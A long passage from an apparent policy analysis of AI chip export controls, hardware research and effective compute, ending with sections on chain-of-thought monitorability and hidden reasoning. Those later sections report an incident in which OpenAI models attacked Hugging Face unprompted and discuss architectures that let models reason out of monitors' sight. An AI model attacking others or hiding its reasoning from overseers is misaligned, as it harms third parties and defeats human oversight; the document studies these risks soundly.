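The two groups of importers may have differed from the start, because officials mainly kept the products with the greatest military value. When Liu and colleagues matched companies by size, past research and other characteristics, the rise in patents remained but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The supplier result is less secure. Records of who supplied whom begin only in 2014, so some suppliers may have won their customers by innovating after 2007, which would exaggerate the effect.

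*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The researchers identified 182 listed Chinese companies in an international patent database, dropped those listed before 2013, and matched the rest with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patenting histories. After listing, a company's patent applications fell 9.9% compared with its match, or 14.0% when the researchers gave more weight to frequently cited patents.

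Both results can hold because the two policies had different effects. The 2007 rule made certain goods scarce, and the theory of directed technical change predicts more research on ways to replace or save a scarce input. Putting a company on the Entity List also makes goods scarce, but it cuts the company off from American researchers too, so controls can increase the reward for an invention while making it harder to produce. In Cao and colleagues' data, the fall in patents came mainly from companies that had worked with American inventors, while listed companies without such partners patented more than before. American inventors had contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants won through the main foreign and international routes between 2002 and 2012, so losing them was serious.

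The two studies largely agree about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that patenting rose modestly in the fields that sanctioned technologies draw on, and fell in the fields that build on them. Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues followed companies for six years after the 2007 rule, but the number of Chinese companies on the Entity List didn't jump until 2018, so many of them had little time to respond. Companies on the list may also file fewer patents because they expect to sell less abroad or want to keep their work secret, so their inventions may have fallen by less than their patents.

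Neither study covers the AI chip controls, but each covers a situation similar to one in the Chinese AI industry. DeepSeek, like the importers in Liu and colleagues' study, lost access to a product. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and lost access to the best foreign factories as well.

### How Chinese AI companies adapted

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the NVIDIA chips with slow links. Its technical report describes several ways it worked around the slow links. DeepSeek avoided splitting individual layers across chips during training, because that method requires chips to exchange data most often. The eight experts that V3 uses for each token could be on eight different servers, but DeepSeek limited each token to four, which halved the maximum number of copies of a token's data sent over the slow network between servers. DeepSeek also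 used 20 of the 132 processor cores on each chip to manage communication, and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time.

This is close to what Hicks would have predicted. The 2022 rule had made bandwidth between chips scarce but not arithmetic, and DeepSeek gave up about 15% of each chip's cores to use the links between chips better. Its other savings are weaker evidence that the controls redirected innovation. DeepSeek also found a way to compress the key-value cache, but the H800 has the same memory bandwidth as the H100, so the controls had not made memory bandwidth scarcer. Memory was expensive for everyone, and companies with unrestricted chips also found these ideas useful. The French company Mistral, for example, used a very similar design for its Large 3 model in 2025.

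Huawei responded with hardware. Its Ascend 910C chip does 16-bit arithmetic at about a third the speed of NVIDIA's B200, so in 2025 Huawei began selling CloudMatrix 384, a system that joins 384 of the Ascend chips with optical links. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the power figures below.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVIDIA rack of B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion calculations per second) | 300,000 | 162,000 |
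| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Power (kilowatts) | about 560 | about 145 |

Huawei's system is faster overall but uses about twice as much energy per calculation. Huawei made up for weak chips with electricity and optical equipment, which are much easier to get in China than advanced processors.

Huawei's plans for 2026 went further in the same direction. In September 2025 it announced the Ascend 950, which has a lower TPP than the 910C (about 8,000, compared with about 12,500) but links more than 2.5 times as fast. One version, for prefill, has cheaper memory, and the other, for decoding and training, has faster memory. Amazon later made a similar split with Trainium3SR. Huawei scheduled the decoding version and a system of 8,192 chips for the last quarter of 2026. Rubin has more than 17 times the TPP of a single Ascend 950, so Huawei still depends on connecting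 very large numbers of chips.

Memory has been harder to replace. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before the December 2024 rule took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for roughly 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. It expected CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 chips. Huawei says the Ascend 950 uses HBM of its own design, but it still needs a factory to make the memory. If SemiAnalysis was roughly right, Chinese chipmakers still depended heavily on their stockpile in late 2026.

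China found a way round slow links sooner than it replaced foreign HBM. Both shortages gave companies good reason to act, so the strength of the incentive does not explain the difference. DeepSeek mostly needed skilled engineers and new software, while CXMT needs advanced manufacturing equipment, which the United States also restricts, and years of production experience. The November 2026 rule on rented chips suggests that Chinese companies still wanted American hardware, since there would otherwise have been little reason for the rule.

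### Research at American and allied companies

Controls could also slow research outside China by taking away sales that help pay for it. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examines 30 large chip companies from the United States and allied countries. It identifies the companies affected by the controls from executives' statements to investors, then compares research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls.

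| Controls | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Huawei, 2019 | About +30% | About +30% |
| AI chip controls, 2022 | +68% | +27% |

This is fairly good evidence that the controls caused no large fall in research, but it doesn't rule out some harm. The companies affected in 2022 also gained most from the AI boom, which began within weeks of the controls, and CSIS suggests this as one reason their research didn't fall. Those companies might have spent even more on research if they had kept all their Chinese customers.

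*Decoupling Risks*, by ITIF, a think tank that wants to keep chip controls to a minimum, models a much larger shock. It calculates that if American chip companies lost all their sales to China, they would lose about $77 billion of revenue in the first year and then spend about $14 billion less on research, out of a total of $56 billion. If they lost only a tenth of those sales, they would cut research spending by about $1 billion. The CSIS and ITIF findings are compatible because CSIS measured the effect of limited controls during a boom, while ITIF modelled a complete loss of the market.

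ITIF's result depends on the assumption that companies always spend 17.7% of their revenue on research. ITIF calls this conservative because it expects the share to fall when revenue falls. But at NVIDIA the share fell while revenue was rising. Between its 2024 and 2026 financial years, NVIDIA's research spending grew by only about 6 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. If the whole industry cut research at that rate, losing $77 billion of sales would reduce research spending by about $5 billion. Companies may behave differently when sales fall than when they grow, but NVIDIA's research spending kept rising in the year it lost most of its H20 sales.

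CSIS and ITIF both look at how much companies spend on research, not what they research. The direction of research probably changed less than the amount spent, because Chinese AI companies had wanted much the same features as American ones. NVIDIA would have had more reason to redirect its research if it had lost customers with different needs, such as scientists who use 64-bit arithmetic.

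## What it means for the pace of AI progress

AI developers can build better models by using more chips, better chips or better algorithms. Forecasters combine all three in a measure called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new training method reaches the same accuracy with half the calculations, effective compute doubles even though nobody has bought a chip. For the chips sold in a given year,

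effective compute = money spent × calculations per dollar × software efficiency

Chip research mainly affects the middle term. The table gives rough recent growth rates for all three.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent on chips | 1.7-fold | 0.75 |
| Calculations per dollar | 1.5-fold | 0.58 |
| Software efficiency | 1.7- to 2.5-fold | 0.75 to 1.33 |

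The first two rows are based on estimates by Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Performance per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, so higher spending accounts for the remaining growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures for individual chips are consistent with this, as they add up to sales of $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or growth of 76% a year.

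*GATE* cites studies from 2020 to 2024 which found that better software halves the computing needed to reach a given accuracy every 9 to 16 months. Progress may be faster now. Epoch AI has found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Little of that drop comes from better chips, but some comes from competition between AI companies rather than from better software.

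By these figures, better chips account for only 22% to 28% of the doublings, so faster chip research would have a limited effect on AI progress unless it removed a bottleneck that doesn't show up in a simple count of calculations.

### What a dollar buys

According to Epoch AI, a dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second of chip performance in early 2023 and 1,400 billion by the end of 2025, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI calculates this each quarter by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them. It measures performance as speed times bit length, as does the TPP measure used in export controls.

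Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The overall trend could be anywhere from 36% to 66% a year, but a comparison over a longer period also gives about 49%. NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 provides about 37 times as many bit-operations per dollar as its P100 of 2016.

Performance per dollar depends on prices as well as technology. Epoch AI counts NVIDIA's chips at the price customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturers. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e appears to give 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. If cloud companies keep replacing NVIDIA's chips with their own, average performance per dollar will rise even if no chip gets better.

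A single measure also hides large differences between users. The next table compares one Rubin GPU with one H100, using NVIDIA's specifications.

| Measure | Gain from the H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|
| Calculations in the shortest format (8 bits, then 4) | 17.5-fold |
| Bit-operations | 8.8-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.7-fold |
| 16-bit calculations | 4.0-fold |
| Link bandwidth | 3.3-fold |

A developer who can move to 4 bits gets the 17.5-fold gain, but one who keeps the same number format and decodes for a few users at a time gains at most 5.7-fold.

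### Why direction affects pace

Suppose a task spends 80% of its time moving data from memory and 20% on arithmetic, and the chip can't do both at once. If bandwidth becomes m times as high and arithmetic a times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / (0.8/m + 0.2/a)

| Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as fast | Unchanged | 1.22-fold |
| Infinitely fast | Unchanged | 1.25-fold |
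| Unchanged | 4 times as high | 2.5-fold |
| 10 times as fast | 4 times as high | 4.5-fold |

Faster arithmetic alone, however fast, cannot speed up the task as much as quadrupling the bandwidth does. Once bandwidth has quadrupled, the task spends equal time on arithmetic and on moving data, and making arithmetic ten times faster brings a 1.8-fold speed-up instead of 1.22-fold. Real chips overlap the two kinds of work to some extent. If they overlapped them completely, as the roofline rule assumes, faster arithmetic would not speed up the task without more bandwidth, and quadrupling the bandwidth would make the task four times as fast.

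Measurements of the world's chips show the same effect. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an Epoch AI index that rates chips for inference by their memory and links as well as their arithmetic. Li uses this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The world's chips could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents per unit of arithmetic as a year earlier.

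This is good evidence that memory and links have sped up the use of AI by more than figures for arithmetic speed suggest. But it covers only one year, when racks of 72 GPUs were replacing servers of eight, and designers cannot repeat a change of that size every year.

The fair comparison for the 4.6-fold figure is the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit arithmetic, not the 2.5-fold growth in sales. The 4.6-fold figure counts all the chips sold to date, while the 2.5-fold figure counts only new sales, and the two can grow at different rates. If companies sell 1 unit of computing power in the first year, then 6, 15 and 37.5, the running total goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5. Sales grow 2.5-fold in each of the last two years, but the total grows 3.1-fold and then 2.7-fold, because the early total was so small. Something similar happened in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that new installations grew 2.7-fold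 and the world's stock of AI computing tripled. The two figures also measure different things, since the 2.5-fold figure leaves out memory and links.

### How research spending turns into better chips

Economists usually describe research progress with an equation like this one, which GATE uses for hardware:

growth rate of H = θ × I^λ × H^(−φ)

H is the number of calculations a dollar buys, I is yearly research spending, and θ measures how productive research is. If λ is below 1, doubling spending less than doubles H's growth rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same ideas. If φ is above zero, progress gets harder as hardware improves, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Research spending then has to grow at φ/λ times the growth rate of H to keep that rate constant.

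The best-known measurement of this effect concerns Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Effort therefore grew about 7% a year, but transistor counts grew about 35%, so a 1% rise in effort went with roughly a 5% rise in transistors over the long run. GATE uses a similar estimate for GPUs, 5.2%, which Tom Davidson derived from data for 2006 to 2022.

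The value of λ is much less certain. GATE starts from 0.4, which comes from research on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of its development. It cuts this to 0.14 because research labour grows more slowly than spending. At 0.14, doubling the world's hardware research budget from $100 billion a year would raise the growth rate only from 27.5% to 30.3%.

GATE also caps H at 100,000 times its present level to represent the physical limits of today's kind of chip. Growth slows as hardware approaches the cap on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold improvement takes it a fifth of the way and cuts growth by a fifth.

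These values imply that AI money has a small effect on the pace of hardware progress. Suppose the whole industry's research spending grew 37% a year, as NVIDIA's has, reaching 4.8 times its starting level after five years. A dollar would then buy 3.9 times as many calculations as at the start, compared with 3.4 times as many if spending had stayed flat, so the extra money would make hardware only 14% better. At the top of GATE's range, where λ is 1, the same money would make it about four times as good, so this result depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows well.

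GATE's starting growth rate compounds to about 32% a year, lower than Epoch AI's 49% but close to an older figure for the largest AI supercomputers. According to Epoch AI, their performance doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months, so performance per dollar grew about 33% a year. The slower rate may suit full systems better, because a supercomputer's cost includes networking and other equipment as well as chips.

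More seriously, H counts only calculations, so if a company moved research money from arithmetic to memory, GATE would record slower progress even if decoding became much faster. When arithmetic has improved faster than memory, moving existing research money to memory could speed up AI more than increasing the budget would.

### Reasons to expect faster progress

Larger budgets probably have only a modest effect on their own, so the case for acceleration depends more on removing bottlenecks and using AI to design chips. Memory and links can still improve a lot, and customers will pay for the improvement. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

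NVIDIA already uses AI throughout chip design. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company is working with Cadence and Synopsys, which make widely used chip-design software. Engineers spend years simulating a chip, verifying that it works and laying out its circuits. Tim Costa, who runs computational engineering at NVIDIA, says AI lets them explore far more designs and check each one more often. NVIDIA also runs chip-design software on its new CPU, Vera, which in early tests was 1.5 times as fast as an AMD system.

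AI labour could make research respond more strongly to spending. GATE lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14 because it is hard to hire human researchers fast enough to keep up with spending. A company can run more copies of an AI agent whenever it has the chips. At 0.4, doubling research raises the growth rate of hardware by 32% instead of 10%. Using 0.4 assumes that AI agents can do all of the work, including physical tests that take time in a laboratory or factory.

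Shorter design times would bring a separate, one-off gain. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year and every future chip arrives a year earlier, buyers at any given date get 1.49 times the performance per dollar they would have had, but growth then continues at the old rate. Costa also presents AI as a way to cope with chips too complex for traditional design methods, so some of the benefit may only keep design from slowing down.

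### Reasons to expect slower progress

Some past gains cannot continue for long. By Dally's account, shorter number formats produced five of the twelve doublings in NVIDIA's inference speed, and the formats can be halved only a few more times. Memory costs also limit how cheap a chip can become. HBM makes up about 63% of component costs, so halving the cost of everything else would lower the total by less than a fifth.

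The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Developers have made up the difference by using a larger share of the world's chips for each run and training for longer. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, so growth in training compute will eventually have to slow towards that of the chip supply.

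New factories take time. GATE cites a study of 635 chip factories, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The model represents such delays as a rising cost. If companies add chips each year equal to a fraction g of the existing stock, GATE's default values multiply the normal cost by

((1 + 2g)^4 − 1) / (8g)

Adding half the existing stock in a year would cost 3.75 times the normal price. In 2025 the stock tripled, which means that twice the existing stock was added in a year. That would cost 39 times the normal price. Buyers paid far less than that. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025.

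GATE's costs may have been wrong for 2025 but could fit the next few years better. AI chips were a small part of the industry, so their makers could expand by taking factory capacity from other products. AI orders now take up about half of the world's DRAM and flash capacity. Taking the rest would allow only one more doubling, and further growth would need new factories or chips that use less memory. Processors have more room, because the four big American designers used only about 12% of advanced processor silicon in 2025 and could double that about three times.

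Money may be the firmest limit on the pace of AI progress. If NVIDIA's annual revenue grew 1.7-fold a year for another five years, it would reach about $6.6 trillion, roughly a fifth the size of the American economy. Rising spending currently accounts for more of the growth in AI computing power than better chips do, so progress would slow if spending levelled off, even if chip research went very well.

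### Three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three ways AI could speed up its own development. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. These feedback loops have very different delays.

| Loop | Delay before AI research benefits | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Days to months | Every chip, including those already installed |
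| Chip design | Usually two years or more | Only chips bought afterwards |
| Chip production | About two years for a new factory | The number of chips |

A company can install more efficient code within days, while a new training method may need a training run of weeks or months before it helps. New chips take longer, and even Google's first TPU, which was developed quickly, took 15 months. NVIDIA's engineers are now using its Vera chip to help design the successor, Rosa, which Burt reports is due in 2028. Once a chip is released, developers have to learn to use its new features, and according to Epoch AI, new number formats have taken three to four years to come into widespread use. AI could help existing factories produce more chips sooner than it could help build new factories, but only until the existing ones reach their limits.

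In GATE, better software improves the whole stock of chips at once, while better hardware improves only new purchases. Suppose the existing stock is 100 units of computing and a year's purchases would normally add 150. Software that is twice as efficient doubles the total from 250 to 500. Chips that are twice as good for the same money add 300 units, which raises the total from 250 to 400, a 1.6-fold gain. If purchases normally added only 25 units, the better chips would raise the total from 125 to 150, a 1.2-fold gain. The current boom therefore helps new designs spread quickly, and a slump in spending would delay their effect.

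The chip-design loop may be slower than the software loop, but each improvement could speed up later progress more. Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of research grows in proportion to efficiency. The growth rate is then proportional to efficiency raised to the power λ − φ. With GATE's value of 0.4 for λ, this exponent is 0.08 for software (φ = 0.32) and about 0.32 for hardware (φ = 0.077). Each doubling of efficiency would therefore raise the growth rate by 6% for software and 25% for hardware. If λ were slightly lower, at 0.3, each doubling of software efficiency would reduce its growth rate.

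The software loop may also depend on chips, because AI researchers need computing to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two conflicting estimates of how well researchers can substitute for computing. If they are strong substitutes, a company could greatly speed up software research with the chips it has. If they are close to perfect complements, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, and software could not get far ahead of hardware.

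### How much warning there would be

Warning time is the period between the first clear signs that AI is approaching a dangerous capability and the point when AI reaches it. Suppose such a capability needs 100 times today's effective compute. Nobody knows the real threshold, but a fixed number lets us compare cases. The table assumes that software efficiency now doubles every year, and "twice as fast" means twice as many doublings in the same time.

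| Case | Growth in effective compute per year | Years until 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Current rates continue | 5.0-fold | 2.9 |
| Calculations per dollar improve twice as fast | 7.5-fold | 2.3 |
| Software improves twice as fast | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| Calculations per dollar stop improving | 3.4-fold | 3.8 |
| Spending on chips stops growing | 3.0-fold | 4.2 |

The second row puts the 100-fold increase too early, because faster chip research cannot affect today's chips. If the results take two years to reach data centers, the increase arrives only two months earlier than at current rates, rather than seven. A software speed-up could begin almost immediately and bring the date forward by more than ten months.

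AI progress that sped up because of better hardware would also be easier to see than progress that sped up because of better software. Chip companies announce designs well before they sell them, and factories, memory orders and power connections are difficult to hide. Governments would probably have a year or more to notice. Faster software research could happen almost entirely inside one company, with few outward signs until the company released a model or told someone.

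Hardware made for inference could also shorten the warning, because a model can often do harder tasks if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. GATE assumes that, within limits, 10 to 100 times as much computing during inference can substitute for 10 times as much during training. At a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, the capacity to run agents rises 100-fold in about three years. A model that passes a safety test with the inference computing available today might therefore become dangerous later without further training, because someone can afford to run it for longer. Evaluators could reduce this risk by testing models with much more computing than ordinary users have.

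A slowdown would usually give governments and safety researchers more time, but a slowdown caused by scarce memory could end abruptly. In the earlier example of a Rubin GPU running Llama 3 70B, nine tenths of the chip's arithmetic capacity was idle even when its memory was full. A new algorithm that needed far less memory traffic could use much of that capacity and, in the extreme case, increase output tenfold. Because it would be software, it could reach millions of installed chips within weeks.

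## What it means for the kinds of AI built and who can run them

Researchers sometimes give up on a good idea because the computers of their day run it badly. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. By 1989 researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including a way to calculate how each weight should change. But CPUs were slow at multiplying large matrices, and most AI research relied on explicit logical rules, which suited the computers and programming languages of the time. GPUs changed this by accident, since their makers had designed them for graphics. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores for a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two CPU cores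 and four GPUs.

Chip companies now deliberately design for neural networks, which may favour the network designs that are already dominant. Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of network whose computation is mostly large matrix multiplications. Chip designers therefore include many matrix units, which makes transformers run faster and gives researchers more reason to choose them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that this loop also brings transformers better tools and more investment, which can make their success look inevitable. Software adds to this effect. Patel and Singh attribute the GPU's position largely to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and find that GPUs remain the default even where competing chips match or exceed their specifications.

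Capsule networks are an example of the loop. They are an image-recognition design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. Hooker describes a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard on how hard these networks are to train. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which are built around matrix multiplication.

Image generators are some evidence against the idea that hardware shapes which kinds of AI get built. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) finds that chipmakers adapted their hardware only after each new class of model had become established, and that model designers rarely considered hardware limits beforehand. But the same paper weakens this evidence by reporting that early image generators did well on GPUs partly because they were small enough to fit in memory and easy to run in parallel. Hardware can determine which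 ideas succeed even if nobody thinks about it when proposing them.

Mixture-of-experts models are a better counterexample. They were awkward to run on groups of eight GPUs, but developers used them anyway, and NVIDIA then built groups of 72. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) recommend that researchers do this deliberately, by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available to create a market for them.

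Researchers have measured how much slower unusual designs run, but the claim that better ideas have lost because of this is unproven. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The loop between AI demand and chip design probably hinders designs that avoid large matrix multiplications much more than those that arrange them in new ways.

### What memory and fast decoding favour

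More memory favours larger sparse models, such as mixture-of-experts models, because extra experts take up memory but add little arithmetic. Ma and Patterson expect that high-bandwidth flash, with about ten times the capacity of today's memory, would make much bigger models of this kind affordable.

More memory also favours longer inputs, because the key-value cache grows with every token. At 8 bits, Llama 3 70B takes up 70 gigabytes and the cache for a conversation of 128,000 tokens about 21. NVIDIA's H200, with 141 gigabytes, has room for three such conversations, and Rubin, with 288, has room for ten. Rubin holds about three times as many with about twice the memory because the weights take up the same space on both chips. Flash could help here too if the material changes slowly, as in Ma and Patterson's examples of a store of web pages for search, a code database for programming and a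 collection of research papers for tutoring.

Faster decoding favours long reasoning, because users will wait only so long for an answer. Amazon's Ergo needs 250 seconds to write 100,000 tokens at its ordinary speed, but about 45 seconds at the top speed Amazon reports for its new decode system. Developers can let a model write five times as many reasoning tokens in the same time. Faster decoding also favours chains of agents, where each agent waits for the one before.

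When a chip's arithmetic units sit idle waiting for memory, diffusion models have an advantage because they work on many tokens at once. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's DiffusionGemma, which starts with a block of 256 random tokens and usually revises the whole block 12 to 16 times. Each pass through the network therefore yields an average of 16 to 21 finished tokens, compared with one for a model that writes a token at a time. For a single user, the saving in memory traffic is smaller, at about 2.5 to 3.3 times fewer bytes of weights read per token, because processing 256 tokens together may need nearly all of the model's 26 billion parameters, while processing one needs only about 4 billion.

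These figures are calculated from specifications and show which designs the hardware can run efficiently. It is harder to establish how far developers change their designs in response, because larger models, longer inputs and longer reasoning also give better results, so developers would want them on any chip.

### Readable and hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in a chain of thought, which people or other AI systems can read for signs of bad intentions. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile way to oversee AI in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It has already helped investigators understand an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains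 of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*).

Models write out their reasoning partly because a standard transformer has no other way to think for long. Each token passes through the layers once, from bottom to top. Later tokens can use its intermediate results, but only in layers above the ones that produced them, so only the written token returns to the bottom for more processing. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a written token carries little information. In Llama 3 70B, choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while the values behind that choice take up 16 kilobytes, or about 131,000 bits.

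Two kinds of design let a model do more computation without writing it out. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times for each token. Latent feedback, proposed by Wang and colleagues, sends the top layer's values back to the bottom layer along with the written token.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a way to measure how much hidden reasoning a design allows. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations that does not pass through something people can interpret. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

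depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values that represent each token, and S is the number of tokens in the context. The formula rounds both logarithms up. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8,192 values per token, which gives these results for a context of 128,000 tokens:

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard | 6,880 |
| Twice as many values per token | 7,200 |
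| All layers run twice in a loop | 13,760 |
| Latent feedback across 10,000 tokens | 68.8 million |

Making a standard model wider hardly changes the depth of calculation it can do between points of readable text, but latent feedback multiplies this depth by the number of tokens. Wang and colleagues say their method adds no depth to decoding, which is true of the total depth. The chain of calculations is just as long without feedback, but it passes through readable text at every token.

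### Which way the hardware pushes

Today's chips discourage latent feedback during training. They train transformers efficiently by processing every token of a text at once, but with full feedback, each token has to wait for the one before it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that this conflict is fundamental, because a model that keeps updating an internal state indefinitely cannot be trained on a whole text in parallel.

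Wang and colleagues found a partial way round this. They run the whole text through the model in parallel, shift the top-layer values along by one position, and run it again. In one test with a 1-billion-parameter model, they gave 75% of training batches one pass, 22% two passes and 3% three. That averages 1.28 passes, or 28% more computing. Without the three-pass batches, the feedback became unstable when it ran for longer than in training. The finished models roughly matched standard ones trained on 1.5 times as much text, so the method may already save more computing than it adds, at least at this small scale.

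During decoding, by contrast, the hardware favours feedback, because the model has to produce tokens one at a time anyway and feedback adds less than 1% to the calculations. If feedback also shortens the written reasoning, as Wang and colleagues found in some tests, the chip reads the weights fewer times. If a company spends as much on running a model as on training it, written output would have to shrink by 28% to cover the extra training cost, assuming quality stayed the same. If the company spends three times as much on running it, a 9% cut would be enough. The shift towards inference therefore strengthens the incentive to hide reasoning.

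Scarce memory also encourages loops, because two passes through 60 layers give about the same depth as one pass through 120, with half as many layers to store. Faster decoding discourages them, because developers gain less from avoiding tokens that are quick to generate. All of this is inferred from hardware constraints, and nobody seems to have measured how much chip design affects developers' choice between readable and hidden reasoning.

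The existing measurements of past models are fairly reassuring. Sheffield and colleagues found that opaque serial depth has grown slowly in models with public weights, and that none that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. DiffusionGemma has up to 28.6 times the depth of the ordinary Gemma model it came from if the hidden values that pass between its revisions count as opaque. But Engels and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, could replace those values with a few likely tokens per position without making the model less capable. Counting those tokens as readable reduces the ratio to 1.1, and monitors did about as well on both models. Engels and colleagues warn that these results depend on details of DiffusionGemma's design and might not hold for later models.

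OpenAI's Astra is a harder case. In September 2026 the tech publication The Information reported that part of the model uses loops. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company's current leading models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, but Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear. They think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

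The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka doubts that loops are to blame. His *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) explains how they work, and 华尔街见闻's Chinese version, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, summarises the conclusion. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs fewer tokens to work through them. OpenAI's earlier Luna model used 80% more tokens than its Sol model to reach similar performance, and nobody took that to mean Sol was harder to interpret.

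OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) partly supports both sides. It finds that some changes in architecture make models better at reasoning without written steps, but so does training a base model that predicts text better. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. If so, faster chips may reduce readable reasoning even if every company keeps the standard transformer, because they make better base models affordable.

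Researchers can still detect some hidden reasoning by training a probe, a small classifier that looks for patterns in a network's internal values. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites one study in which probes predicted misaligned behaviour more reliably than the written reasoning did, and another in which probes detected misaligned behaviour in a model that reasons in hidden states. But a probe finds only what someone trained it to find, so it can miss unexpected problems that a person might notice when reading a chain of thought.

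### Cheaper monitoring and cheaper misuse

A monitor mostly reads text, which takes less chip time per token than writing it because the chip can process many tokens of existing text at once (prefill). At 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, a Rubin GPU could read about 50,000 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B. The same chip could write at most about 10,800 tokens a second with its memory full of 8,192-token conversations. A monitor as large as the model it checks would add roughly a fifth to the chip time, and a smaller one would add less.

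Chips made for decoding could change that ratio. If writing became five times cheaper and the cost of reading stayed the same, monitoring would cost about as much as the work it monitors. The cost of monitoring wouldn't rise, but a company under pressure to cut costs might be more tempted to skip it.

Cheap inference also helps people who misuse AI, because they can try more often. If each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the price of inference falls tenfold, 100 attempts cost what ten did before. Defenders can use the same cheap inference to search for weaknesses first, so the overall effect is uncertain. Cheap inference also makes monitoring cheaper, but that doesn't seem to help against someone who runs a model at home, because a company can monitor only the models it runs.

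### Who can train and who can run powerful models

Training powerful models favours large companies because it needs many chips with fast links between them. Even a full rack of 72 Rubin GPUs would take about 21 months to train Llama 3 70B. Training methods that need less communication let separate sites share a run, but the largest runs still depend on big clusters.

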